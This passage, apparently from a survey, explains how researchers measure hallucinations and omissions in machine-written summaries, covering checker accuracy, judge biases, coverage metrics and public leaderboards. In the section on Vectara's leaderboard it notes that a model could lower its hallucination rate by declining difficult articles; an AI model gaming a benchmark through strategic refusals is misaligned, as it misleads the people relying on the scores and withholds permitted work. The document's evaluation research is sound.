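FaithJudge also needs human annotations of other summaries of the same article, so it can't check summaries of new articles. It suits a benchmark with a fixed set of articles, where annotators label summaries once and the judge then scores each new model. For the ten models in *FaithBench*, FaithJudge's ranking put 6 of the 45 possible pairs in a different order from the human ranking, compared with 16 for Vectara's leaderboard, which relies on HHEM. The comparison favoured FaithJudge because its prompts had included the same articles and human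 labels.

### What newer models have changed

Newer language models make better judges. Si and colleagues tested several on twelve datasets after other researchers had removed ambiguous items and corrected wrong labels. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims, so they aren't directly comparable with balanced accuracy.

| Checker | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
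| AlignScore | 75.6 |
| GPT-4o | 76.1 |
| MiniCheck (7B) | 80.7 |
| o3 | 82.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 |
| FaithLens (8B) | 86.4 |

FaithLens is a small model that gives a reason with each verdict. To train it, Si and colleagues had a larger model write explanations and kept those that led to the right label and made that label easier to predict. They then rewarded FaithLens for correct verdicts and for explanations that helped a weaker model reach the correct verdict. Checking 1,200 items cost about $0.10 with FaithLens, compared with $15.30 with GPT-5.2.

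In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (October 2026), Liu, Xue and colleagues tested a newer judge, GPT-6 Sol, on 2,675 responses from *RAGTruth*, not all of them summaries. Its balanced accuracy was 82.65%, below the 85.1% that GPT-4o had scored on the *RAGTruth* summaries alone, but the two figures come from different items and prompts. GPT-6 Sol also had to give its verdict without an explanation, which may have lowered its score.

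Liu and colleagues were mainly interested in decision models, which choose between fixed verdicts and give each a probability instead of writing text. One of these, pplx, scored 82.66% on the same items at less than 1% of the cost. The two models scored almost the same but tended to make opposite errors. GPT-6 Sol missed only 5.9% of the unfaithful responses but wrongly flagged 28.8% of the faithful ones, while pplx missed 31.5% of the unfaithful responses and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the faithful ones.

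Sending the items on which pplx was least confident to a second decision model raised balanced accuracy slightly, to 84.6%. This approach depends on a model being less confident when it is wrong, which isn't always true. Across five kinds of error, GPT-6 Sol reported a confidence of at least 90% in 69% of its mistakes.

Recent results lie mostly between 80% and 90%, and the human labels may now partly limit them. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the labels on 86% to 89% of news summaries in two older datasets. These figures are plain accuracy, and 81.6% of the summaries in one of the datasets, SummEval, were labelled faithful, so a checker that approved every summary there would have scored nearly as well.

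Two of the researchers then reviewed 141 summaries on which the models and the original label did not all agree. Where both models contradicted the label, the reviewers sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases from one dataset and 55 of 63 from the other. They had read the models' reasons first, which could have swayed them, but they still rejected 18 of the 22 objections that GPT-5 Mini raised alone. Some of the false alarms in tests such as the one by Liu and colleagues are therefore probably real errors that the annotators overlooked, though nobody has shown how many.

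### Biases of judges

A judge's own knowledge can also interfere with a check against the source. Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, tested this by adding descriptions to faithful summaries. In one example, the source mentions Belfast but not its country. One version of the summary adds that Belfast is a city in the United Kingdom, and another that it is a city in America. The source supports neither addition, but the first is true.

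Language-model judges had to sort 1,336 summaries into faithful ones, ones that added true information missing from the source, and ones that added false information. GPT-4o reached a macro-F1 of 0.46, compared with 0.32 for random guessing. The true additions were the main difficulty, and larger models weren't reliably better at spotting them. This is consistent with judges tending to accept statements that match what they learned in training, even when the source doesn't support them. The task also requires judging whether an addition is true, so the low scores overstate how badly a judge would do at checking support alone.

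The wording of the prompt can make a judge too strict or too lenient. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, had seven judges label 900 answers to general questions. Human annotators had counted an answer as wrong only if it contained something false. When the prompt asked whether a short reference answer supported everything in the response, the judges flagged many correct answers that merely contained extra detail. Asking about factual correctness instead reduced these false alarms for most judges. When checking summaries, the concern is that a prompt asking about "accuracy" or "errors" will let through true additions that the source doesn't support.

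Judges may also favour their own summaries. Some leaderboards guard against this by using judges from several companies, but Tamber and colleagues found no sign of this bias in a small test with three judges. Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked itself second, behind o3-mini, while the other two judges ranked Gemini first.

### Counting shared words, names and numbers

Checkers trained on news can fail on other kinds of text. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) studied hotel highlights, which are short selling points that a language model writes for the travel site trivago from a hotel's description and reviews. Around twenty people had judged each of 120 highlights. The researchers used Spearman's correlation to compare each checker's scores with the share of people who saw an error in each highlight. The correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are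 unrelated.

Counting the words that a highlight shared with the hotel's description gave a correlation of 0.63. Only one trained method did better, a newer NLI model that had learned from more data and reached 0.67. BERTScore reached 0.57, a measure based on sentence meaning (LaBSE) reached 0.12, and an older NLI model reached 0.08.

This count compares the summary with the source, whereas ROUGE usually compares it with a reference summary. It probably works here because highlights are short and reuse the description's vocabulary, so a word that isn't in the description is often a sign of invented content. One invented highlight gave a Dubai hotel views across the Hudson River, which isn't in the description. But word overlap can't distinguish "breakfast is included" from "breakfast is not included".

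Overlap with the source also failed on the HaluEval summaries, where Faujdar and Kadvani measured an AUC of 0.563. ChatGPT had written the incorrect summaries to sound plausible, so they kept the source's vocabulary and changed a detail. Before using overlap, a company would need to know which kind of error its summariser makes.

The hotel study also had language models mark the exact words that were wrong. GPT-4o marked 556 spans, while two sets of human annotators marked 320 and 315, and its reasons were often nonsensical. The human annotators also marked too much, since trivago's experts found no error in slightly over half of a sample of their spans. The model o3-mini marked very few spans, but those were usually right. Asking the models to be more lenient made them mark more.

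Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, count names, relations and numbers instead of all words. Their Composite Hallucination Index extracts these from the source, the summary and a human-written reference summary. It scores each kind from 0 to 1 by how the three sets overlap, then combines the scores with a harmonic mean, which stays low if any score is low. In one example, a company's revenue grew by 12%, but the summary gives the figure as 18%. The names score 0.92, the relations 0.89 and the numbers 0.36, so the index is about 0.6, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.72. The separate scores also show that the error is in the numbers.

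The index can still misjudge whether the source supports a summary. It gives credit for items that appear in both the summary and the human-written reference but not in the source, so an unsupported addition can raise the score. It also treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 5%, so a summary could change £400,000 to £415,000 without penalty. The basic version can also raise false alarms over names, because it doesn't recognise "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" as the same thing.

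The index did best in one of the tests that Katwe and colleagues ran on SummEval. They averaged its scores for each of 16 summarisation systems, and these averages had a correlation of 0.66 with average human ratings. But those ratings combined faithfulness with fluency, coherence and relevance. For faithfulness alone, the correlation was 0.25, lower than the 0.51 for the relation score by itself. For individual summaries, the index had a correlation of only 0.08, compared with 0.38 for MiniCheck. The index may help developers see what kinds of error a system makes, but it is a poor way to decide whether a particular summary is faithful.

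### When the checker errs more often than the summariser

Suppose 2% of a company's machine-written summaries are unfaithful, or 20 in 1,000. The company doesn't know this, so it estimates the rate by running a checker and reporting the share of summaries flagged. The next table shows what would happen with the error rates that Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-6 Sol and pplx, assuming the human labels are correct.

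| | GPT-6 Sol | pplx |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful summaries flagged, out of 20 | 19 | 14 |
| Faithful summaries flagged, out of 980 | 282 | 31 |
| Reported hallucination rate | 30.1% | 4.5% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 6% | 30% |

The two checkers have the same balanced accuracy, but one gives a rate of unfaithful summaries fifteen times the true rate, and the other about twice. Because so few summaries are unfaithful, the estimated rate depends almost entirely on how often the checker flags faithful ones.

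The company might hope that the checker can at least compare two summarisers, since its errors affect both. The relationship is:

reported rate = false alarm rate + (1 − false alarm rate − miss rate) × true rate

The part in brackets is 0.653 for both checkers. If a second summariser has a true rate of 4%, twice that of the first, its measured rate is 31.4% with GPT-6 Sol, compared with 30.1% for the first summariser, and 5.8% with pplx, compared with 4.5%. With 1,000 summaries, the margin of error for GPT-6 Sol is nearly 3 percentage points either way, so a difference of 1.3 points could easily be chance. For pplx, the margin is about as large as the difference.

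Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true rate, and epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests. The correction works only if the checker's error rates are the same on the company's texts as on the benchmark. If GPT-6 Sol wrongly flags 27% of the company's faithful summaries instead of 28.8%, it reports a rate of 28.3%, and the corrected estimate is an impossible −0.7%. Checkers' scores vary far more than this between datasets, so a company can't safely use error rates from a published test.

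A company can measure a checker's error rates on its own summaries, but that takes a lot of human labelling. To estimate a false alarm rate of about 3% to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence, the company would need annotators to identify about 4,800 faithful summaries. With those labels, it could estimate the hallucination rate directly.

A checker with many false alarms is more useful for deciding which summaries people should read. Reviewers who read the 301 summaries that GPT-6 Sol flags would find 19 of the 20 unfaithful ones and skip about 700 others. Reading only the 45 that pplx flags would take much less time but would miss six of the unfaithful ones.

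## Measuring what a summary leaves out

Because a one-sentence summary can be perfectly faithful and still nearly useless, researchers also measure content coverage, usually as recall over a list of important facts from the source:

recall = important facts that the summary conveys / all important facts on the list

Recall, which some papers call completeness, reverses the direction of a faithfulness check. The checker takes each fact on the list and looks for it in the summary.

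Suppose an editor decides that Eastmere's residents need eight facts from the article: the decision, the start date, the duration, the cost, the county's share, the closure to cars, the new bus route and the shops staying open. The ten-claim summary conveys seven of them but misses the new bus route, wrongly saying that the buses will stop running. A cautious developer then deletes the claims that a checker flags as doubtful.

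| Claims deleted | Faithfulness | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8/10 = 0.80 | 7/8 = 0.88 |
| The buses | 8/9 = 0.89 | 7/8 = 0.88 |
| The buses, the poison and the county's share | 7/7 = 1.00 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| Everything except the decision | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/8 = 0.13 |

Deleting the claim about the buses doesn't lower recall, because that claim never gave the new route. The third row also loses the county's £200,000, which a checker that can't do the arithmetic would flag. The summaries in the last two rows are equally faithful, but a resident who read only the decision would not know that the street was closing.

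Real summaries vary in the same way. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, had 28 models summarise 1,800 conversations, from casual chats to long meetings. Average faithfulness ranged only from 91.0% to 96.4%, while recall ranged from 42.2% to 81.7%. GPT-5 came first on both. The version of Qwen3-235B that reasons before answering had lower faithfulness than the version that doesn't (93.9% against 95.3%) but higher recall (68.9% against 59.8%), so anyone choosing between them on faithfulness alone would pick the one that leaves out more.

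A judge that scores faithfulness usually doesn't report omissions, and it shouldn't. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) prints the instructions for a judge of clinical notes, which tell it not to flag information that is in the transcript but missing from the note. Without a clear instruction, a judge may confuse omissions with unsupported claims. In *Preserving What Matters*, Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues (2026) asked five models to compress several related documents into 100 words. The judge's hallucination scores, where 10 means no hallucination, fell by about 5 points on average, apparently because the judge mistook dropped details for unsupported ones.

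### Deciding which facts are important

The list of important facts can come from human-written summaries, from experts who mark up the source, or from a language model, and these methods give different lists. In *ARC*, Elaraby and Litman (2026) used 40 computer-graphics articles in which annotators had rated each sentence from 1 to 5 for its relevance to a summary. Human-written summaries of the same articles scored only 0.81 to 0.84 for coverage of the arguments in the top-rated sentences. A list taken from those summaries would leave out some of what the annotators thought most relevant.

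Zhou and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro list the key facts in each conversation and then review its own list. Facts that passed the review went straight into the final list. Pairs of human experts reconsidered the 4,759 facts that Gemini had rejected and restored the 1,659 that both members of a pair thought important. The experts' kappa was 0.60, so they often disagreed even though they had the same instructions. Gemini alone chose about 94% of the 27,631 facts in the final lists, and a fact it never proposed could not be included.

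This matters because models and people differ in what they treat as important. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which models summarised texts at set lengths and researchers checked which questions could still be answered from the summaries. The models mostly kept the same information as one another, but their choices matched people's only weakly. A list compiled by one model may therefore give other models credit for choices that a human reader wouldn't make.

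The list also depends on the summary's purpose. In *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights*, Huang, Laban and colleagues (2023) wanted summaries of ten news articles to show where the articles differed. They listed questions that many of the articles answered in different ways, and counted how many of the answers each summary included. Human raters judged 98.4% of GPT-3.5's sentences faithful, but its summaries covered only 35.7% of the answers. A summary of what all ten articles agreed on would have done badly on this test but might still have suited most readers.

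Length is another source of disagreement, because a short summary has to leave out minor facts. Fahimi and colleagues had GPT-4.1 extract between 20 and 100 facts from each document and label each one as a main point or a supporting detail. In 445 contracts, the summaries by eight models conveyed only 6% to 20% of all the facts. The researchers' alternative score rewards main points and penalises details:

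score = share of main points kept × (1 − share of supporting details kept)

A summary that keeps 8 of 10 main points and 10 of 40 details conveys only 36% of the facts but scores 0.6, the share of main points kept (0.8) multiplied by the share of details left out (0.75). Penalising a summary for including a detail is hard to justify when the detail is useful and there is room for it. On a second set of documents, descriptions of software screenshots, human-written summaries scored 0.40, lower than summaries from seven of the eight models.

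Without an agreed list, researchers also have little to test coverage measures against. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) reports that existing benchmarks had no responses labelled for completeness, so its tests used only rough labels.

### Checking legal arguments with ARC

In some fields, a document's structure helps determine what is important. A court's opinion has to state the legal issue, the decision and the reasons for it. Argument Representation Coverage (ARC) measures how much of each a summary keeps. Elaraby and Litman, who developed it, applied it to 1,049 Canadian cases in which annotators had marked the sentences that state issues, reasons and conclusions. These sentences make up under 8% of the opinions but about two thirds of the human-written summaries.

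GPT-4o first splits each important argument into separate facts. A judge then labels each fact as covered, missing or misrepresented in the summary. ARC averages the results within each argument, then across arguments, so each argument has equal weight however many facts it contains. In one example, a court upholds a warrant to search a house for weapons after an attempted armed robbery. The summary conveys one of three facts about the issue, one of three about the reason and both facts about the conclusion, so it scores (1/3 + 1/3 + 1) / 3, or 0.56. Plain recall, which weights all eight facts equally, would be 4/8, or 0.50.

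To test the score, Elaraby and Litman compared it with two legal experts' ratings of 87 summaries. The correlation was 0.59, against 0.54 for ROUGE-1. With so few summaries, that difference could be due to chance. ARC's main advantage is showing which part of the argument is missing.

Eight open-weight models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters wrote summaries of about the same length as the human ones. The best model scored 0.725 on the full set of cases, while the human summaries scored 0.98. The list of important arguments apparently came from the human summaries, so their near-perfect score mostly confirms that the judge works. Depending on the model, the summaries left out 28% to 47% of the important facts and misrepresented only 3% to 6%. The models generally kept conclusions best, and they drew more on the beginning and end of an opinion than on the middle. These are small models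 from 2024, and larger ones would probably miss less.

### Detecting an omission by changing the source

Given a list of facts, a language model can usually tell whether a summary conveys each one. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 reached a macro-F1 of 0.958 against human labels. Near misses are harder to judge, such as when "nearly three quarters" in the source becomes "a large share" in the summary.

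Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, look for such omissions by changing the source. In one of their examples, a speaker at a meeting says that nearly three quarters of primary schools are doing well. The researchers give a language model the transcript and a finished summary, and record the probability that the model assigns to each token of the summary. The model writes nothing itself. The average of the logarithms of these probabilities is the summary's likelihood score, ℓ. They then change "three quarters" in the transcript to "two thirds", leave everything else alone and score the same summary again:

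Δ = ℓ(summary given the original source) − ℓ(summary given the altered source)

Changing the transcript to "two thirds" makes a summary with "nearly three quarters" much less probable, so Δ is large. The change makes less difference if the summary has "a large share" instead, and a small Δ suggests that the summary omits the fact. The full method repeats this with "one half" and "one third" and averages the drops, so that the result depends less on one choice of replacement.

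The test used 80 pairs of summaries from QMSum, a collection of meeting transcripts. Each pair had a human-written original and a copy edited to remove a single fact, such as a quantity, a qualification or the reason for a decision. The table shows the range of AUCs across four open-weight models, where 0.5 is again equivalent to guessing.

| Change to the source | AUC |
|---|---|
| Replace the fact once | 0.713–0.779 |
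| Replace it up to three times and average | 0.764–0.825 |
| Delete the fact | 0.731–0.787 |
| Use a replacement meant for another example | 0.533–0.553 |
| Delete unrelated text | 0.493–0.527 |
| Replace the fact once, minus the effect of rewording it | 0.591–0.624 |

The results in the fourth and fifth rows are close to guessing, so the method responds to the particular fact and not to just any change in the text. Deleting the fact works about as well as replacing it once, which suggests that providing a plausible alternative matters less than the method's design implies.

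The last row is the main problem. Karkehabadi and colleagues also reworded each fact without changing its meaning and subtracted the effect of the rewording. In one case, changing "simple" to "straightforward" reversed the order of the two summaries. After this subtraction, the AUC is below the 0.640 that an ordinary NLI model achieved by checking whether the summary entailed the fact. Much of the method's advantage therefore seems to come from wording that the summary shares with the source, and a good abstractive summary often uses different words. The method also needs access to token probabilities, and someone still has to decide which facts to test.

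### Trading coverage for faithfulness

A summariser can also control the balance between coverage and faithfulness before it writes. The system in *Attributable by Construction* summarises several news articles at once. It extracts claims with the quotations that support them, then merges claims that mean the same thing. It gives each merged claim a score that combines its importance with how well its quotations support it. A claim that appears in more articles counts as more important.

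The system then selects claims one at a time. To avoid repetition, it adjusts the score of each remaining claim:

adjusted score = score − 0.5 × similarity to the closest claim already selected

The system adds the claim with the highest adjusted score and stops when none reaches an admission threshold, θ. For example, a claim with a score of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.5 to one already selected has an adjusted score of 0.55, so the system would admit it if θ were 0.5 but not if θ were 0.6.

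Raising θ makes summaries more faithful but reduces their content coverage. The study varied θ between 0.3 and 0.8 and plotted faithfulness against coverage, producing a curve called a frontier. It did the same for a rival system, Attribute First, by varying how much source text that system could use. The new system's AlignScore was about 0.10 higher than Attribute First's at a coverage of 0.68, and about 0.07 higher at coverages below 0.5. Comparing whole curves is fairer than comparing single settings, where a system might look more faithful only because its summaries include less.

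Correcting a summary after writing it can reduce coverage far more. The system has a final checker that tries to repair unsupported sentences and deletes those it can't fix. When the study applied this checker to summaries by an ordinary language model, the share of supported facts rose from 0.75 to 0.79, but coverage fell from 0.66 to 0.49. On the system's own summaries, the share rose from 0.86 to 0.90 and coverage fell only from 0.62 to 0.60, because the sentences were already linked to quotations and the checker could usually repair them. The study chose its preferred θ of 0.6 by tuning, which doesn't guarantee any level of coverage. Statistical methods can calibrate importance thresholds that do guarantee one.

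### Dropped qualifiers

Some omissions also make a summary unfaithful. Suppose the Eastmere article had said that work would begin in March if the county paid its share. The summary "Work will begin in March" would present a conditional plan as definite. Recall can miss this error. If the list splits the sentence into "work will begin in March" and "the start depends on the county", the summary gets credit for the first fact, even though the article doesn't support it without the second.

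Science summaries often lose qualifiers. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. One abstract reported that two doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as an "effective and safe treatment option" for these patients and omitted the doses, the placebo comparison and the 26-week period.

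The researchers counted a conclusion as generalised if it described whole groups without giving a quantity, put a past result in the present tense, or recommended an action. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had such a conclusion. The table shows how many summaries of those abstracts had one.

| Model | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
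| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made three of these four models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared several models' summaries of full medical articles with those that experts had written for doctors. The models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a generalised conclusion.

These figures probably overstate the number of harmful errors. One summary counted as an overgeneralisation because it said coffee "does not" significantly increase a type of irregular heartbeat, where the abstract said it "did not". Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that abstracts are deliberately cautious, so a study that uses them as the standard will count any broader wording as an error. But the dulaglutide summary would mislead a doctor under either standard. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates may not apply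 to current models.

Developers can ask a judge directly whether a summary keeps the source's qualifiers. A checklist in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes a question on whether the summary overstates a conclusion by dropping words such as "may". One in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) includes a question on whether the summary keeps negations, conditions and exceptions.

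Such questions work best when the qualifier belongs to a claim that the summary makes. If the summary drops a caveat that had its own sentence, every remaining claim can still be supported. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) examines cases in which a language model decided differently after reading a summary of a company's financial disclosure than after reading the full text. The researchers added omitted facts back to the summaries and had the model decide again. For the section of company filings in which managers discuss results, restoring caveats, comparisons and other context brought back the original decision in 37% of cases. Adding the same number of routine or randomly chosen facts did so in 16% to 19%. Plain recall would give the same credit for every restored fact.

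## How often summaries contain unsupported content

Tests published in 2025 found unsupported content in anywhere from under 1% to about 70% of model-written texts. Models differ, but much of this range comes from differences between the tests. Some count sentences while others count whole summaries, and the sources vary from short news items to all the notes from a hospital stay.

### A leaderboard for summaries

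Some of the best-known rates come from Vectara, which makes the HHEM checker and has run a public leaderboard since 2023. Every model gets the same articles and the same prompt, which asks for a concise, factual summary based only on the passage, with no inference or outside knowledge. The summary should be at most 20% of the passage's length and keep its tone. If the text is missing, unreadable, irrelevant or insufficient, the model should reply with a fixed sentence saying it can't summarise it.

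HHEM scores each summary between 0 and 1, and a model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries that score below 0.5. The unit is the whole summary, so a summary with one wrong date counts the same as a mostly invented one if both score below 0.5. A long summary with one small error may score above 0.5 and count as faithful.

Vectara excludes refusals from the hallucination rate, so a model could lower its rate by declining difficult articles. Vectara therefore also reports an "answer rate", the share of articles that each model summarised.

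The original leaderboard used about 1,000 short articles. By August 2025 the leading models had hallucination rates of 0.6% to 1.1%, according to a copy of the table in Ecosyste.ms' *Hallucination Leaderboard*. A rate of 1% on 1,000 articles has a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points, so chance could explain most of the differences between these models.

In late 2025, Vectara switched to a new set of 7,731 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens. It classed 3,792 as simple, including a first-person account of panic attacks, and 3,939 as complex, including one from a processor's reference manual that explains how the states of 16 pins determine how the device starts up. The set also includes articles on law, medicine and finance, where companies are likely to want summaries and errors can be serious.

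The lowest rate on the new articles was 3.3%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller and cheaper models. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B were all above 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released, was at 13.6%. The new articles are harder, so these figures don't mean that models had become less faithful since August. Rates were higher on complex articles than on simple ones, and generally rose with article length.

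Oddly, Flash-Lite did better than much more capable models. The models with rates above 10% can all reason before they answer, and reasoning might lead them to connect facts that the article leaves separate, though results from another leaderboard don't fit this explanation. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports rates measured by FaithJudge, the judge whose prompt includes human annotations of other responses to the same article. The responses include both summaries and answers to questions.

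| Model | Can reason before answering | Responses with unsupported content |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 6.26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 6.65% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 9.78% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 11.94% |
| GPT-4o | No | 15.85% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 16.44% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | No | 20.74% |

Here the three models that can reason before answering have the lowest rates. Flash-Lite may have done well on the other leaderboard because it stays close to the article's wording, which would make mistakes less likely and HHEM less likely to flag its summaries.

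Some of the summaries that HHEM flags are probably faithful. It flagged only 3.3% of Flash-Lite's summaries, so at most 3.3% were wrongly flagged. False alarms could be more common for models that reword the source heavily. HHEM also misses errors, which makes rates too low. In its announcement, Vectara doesn't report how often the commercial version of HHEM agrees with people. Tamber and colleagues tested the open version and found that it was often wrong.

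Vectara also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells access to HHEM and to a tool that corrects hallucinations, and its announcement ends by recommending both. High hallucination rates for famous models help to sell them. The articles are private, so outsiders can't repeat the test, although developers also can't as easily train their models on the articles.

### FACTS Grounding

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a wider range of requests. Its benchmark has 1,719 prompts, each containing a document from the web and a request that needs a long answer. Some requests are for a summary, while others are for answers to questions about the document or for a rewrite of it. In one prompt, for example, the model has to summarise the outcomes for three kinds of complication in a study of pregnancies in women aged 40 and over.

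The documents average 2,500 tokens and the longest has 32,000. Every prompt tells the model to use only the document. The researchers removed prompts that required expert knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning, so difficult subject matter shouldn't usually cause failures.

Language-model judges first check whether each response properly answers the request, then whether the prompt and its document support every claim that needs support. A response that fails either check counts as inaccurate, so a single unsupported claim is enough to fail a long response.

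Checking whether the response answers the request prevents models from scoring well by saying almost nothing. Suppose a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell, and a model replies, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The document supports this sentence, so it would get a perfect faithfulness score, but the judges disqualify it because it doesn't give any of the reasons. Because this check is pass or fail, it doesn't measure content coverage, and a response that leaves out several important points may still pass.

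Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, kept the same prompts for a second version but changed the judges to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. The published score is the average of the two judges' pass rates. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that Kaggle, a data-science platform owned by Google, would hold the private prompts and run the tests. The leaderboard therefore isn't independent of Google, whose models compete on it.

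These are some of the scores from December 2025. The last column is 100% minus the score, so it includes responses that failed because they didn't answer the request.

| Model | Score | Responses that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.1% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 30.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 31.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 37.9% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% | 45.3% |
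| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 54.4% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 63.8% |
| o4-mini | 29.3% | 70.7% |

In March 2026, GPT-5.2 led the table with 76.17%, according to The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter that follows AI leaderboards. Newer models don't always score higher. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 5 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.1 almost 20 points below GPT-5. The margins of error are only 2 to 3 points, but they don't account for mistakes by the judges.

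The failure rates are much higher than the same models' rates on other leaderboards. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on 30.1% of these prompts but had a hallucination rate of 6.26% with FaithJudge. Gemini 3 Pro failed on 31.0%, compared with 13.6% on the HHEM leaderboard. Some of the difference is probably due to longer responses and to disqualifying responses that don't answer the request. False alarms by the judges may account for much of the rest.

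### What a perfect model would score

Cheng and colleagues compared both judges with human labels on 320 responses. The results they report imply that people found 252 of the responses fully supported and 68 not, and that the judges made these decisions:

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported responses rejected, out of 68 | 33 | 46 |
| Supported responses rejected, out of 252 | 42 | 69 |
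| Share of all 320 responses rejected | 23% | 36% |

People rejected 21% of the responses, while the two judges rejected 30% on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the human rate, but only because its mistakes nearly cancelled out. It passed 35 unsupported responses and rejected 42 supported ones.

On average, the judges passed 78% of the supported responses and 42% of the unsupported ones. If they made mistakes at the same rates on the leaderboard, a model would score:

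score = 78% × share supported + 42% × share unsupported

A model that never wrote anything unsupported would score about 78%, so GPT-5.2 would have almost no room to improve. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2%, so about 26% of its responses failed, but about 10% would actually be unsupported.

However, the formula can't be right for every model. It gives a minimum score of 42%, even if every response contains something unsupported, but o3 scored 36.2% and o4-mini 29.3%. Either the judges disqualified many of these models' responses for not answering the request, or they were stricter with them than with the responses in the test. The formula is therefore too rough to correct the scores, but it shows that a failure rate of 26% is compatible with a much lower rate of unsupported responses.

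For the first version of the benchmark, Jacovi and colleagues tested seven prompts for the judges on 402 responses with human labels. Depending on the prompt, GPT-4o passed between 18% and 98% of the unsupported responses. With the prompt that passed the fewest, GPT-4o also rejected 39% of the supported responses. With the prompt the researchers chose, it passed 32% of the unsupported responses and rejected 17% of the supported ones.

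### From sentences to whole summaries

Studies of medical summaries also report very different rates. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, cite two studies from 2025. Asgari and colleagues found hallucination rates of 1–2% and omission rates of 3–4% when models wrote clinical notes in a controlled setting. Williams and colleagues studied summaries of emergency department visits, found that 42% contained at least one hallucinated statement, and reported an omission rate of 47%.

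The 42% counts whole summaries, and longer summaries are more likely to contain an error. If each of a summary's *n* sentences has the same probability, *p*, of containing something unsupported, and errors are independent, the two units are related by:

share of summaries with an error = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 2% of sentences are unsupported, 42% of 27-sentence summaries contain an error. If 1% of sentences are unsupported, summaries reach the same error rate at 54 sentences. Summaries of emergency visits are probably shorter than that. If 1.5% of sentences are unsupported, only 20% of 15-sentence summaries would contain an error.

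The choice of unit can therefore explain part of the gap between the two studies, and the setting probably explains much of the rest. Researchers in a controlled study can choose clean inputs and refine their prompts, whereas the record of an emergency visit may be long, repetitive and inconsistent.

Bedi and colleagues developed a system that marks doubtful sentences for clinicians to review. They tested it on summaries by Llama-3.3-70B in five medical datasets. GPT-5 labelled each sentence as supported or unsupported, which gives a sentence error rate for each dataset. The last column of the next table uses the formula above to estimate how many summaries contain an error.

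| Dataset and source | Sentences in source | Sentences in summary | Unsupported sentences | Estimated summaries with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, findings from a chest X-ray | 8 | 4.9 | 6.6% | 28% |
| SumPubMed, a biomedical research article | 169 | 13 | 4.4% | 44% |
| MIMIC-BHC, notes from a hospital stay | 115 | 17 | 6.1% | 66% |
| ACI-Bench, a doctor's conversation with a patient | 52 | 27 | 4.4% | 70% |
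| Priv-DS, all notes from a hospital admission | 359 | 36 | 8.5% | 96% |

In the X-ray summaries, 6.6% of sentences contain an error, against 4.4% in the notes from doctors' conversations. But only about 28% of the X-ray summaries contain at least one error, compared with about 70% of the conversation notes, because the notes are more than five times as long. Which task looks more reliable therefore depends on whether errors are counted per sentence or per document.

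A doctor about to sign a note needs the note rate, which is how likely a note is to contain an error. A hospital planning how much correction its notes will need should use the sentence rate. In 100 of the conversation notes, about 119 of the 2,700 sentences would be unsupported.

The estimates assume that errors are independent, but errors probably cluster in some summaries. A confusing source could cause several errors, and a model that misunderstands a diagnosis may repeat the mistake in later sentences. If errors were independent, the conversation notes with any errors would have an average of 1.7 each. If they had an average of three each, the same total number of errors would affect only 40% of all notes instead of 70%.

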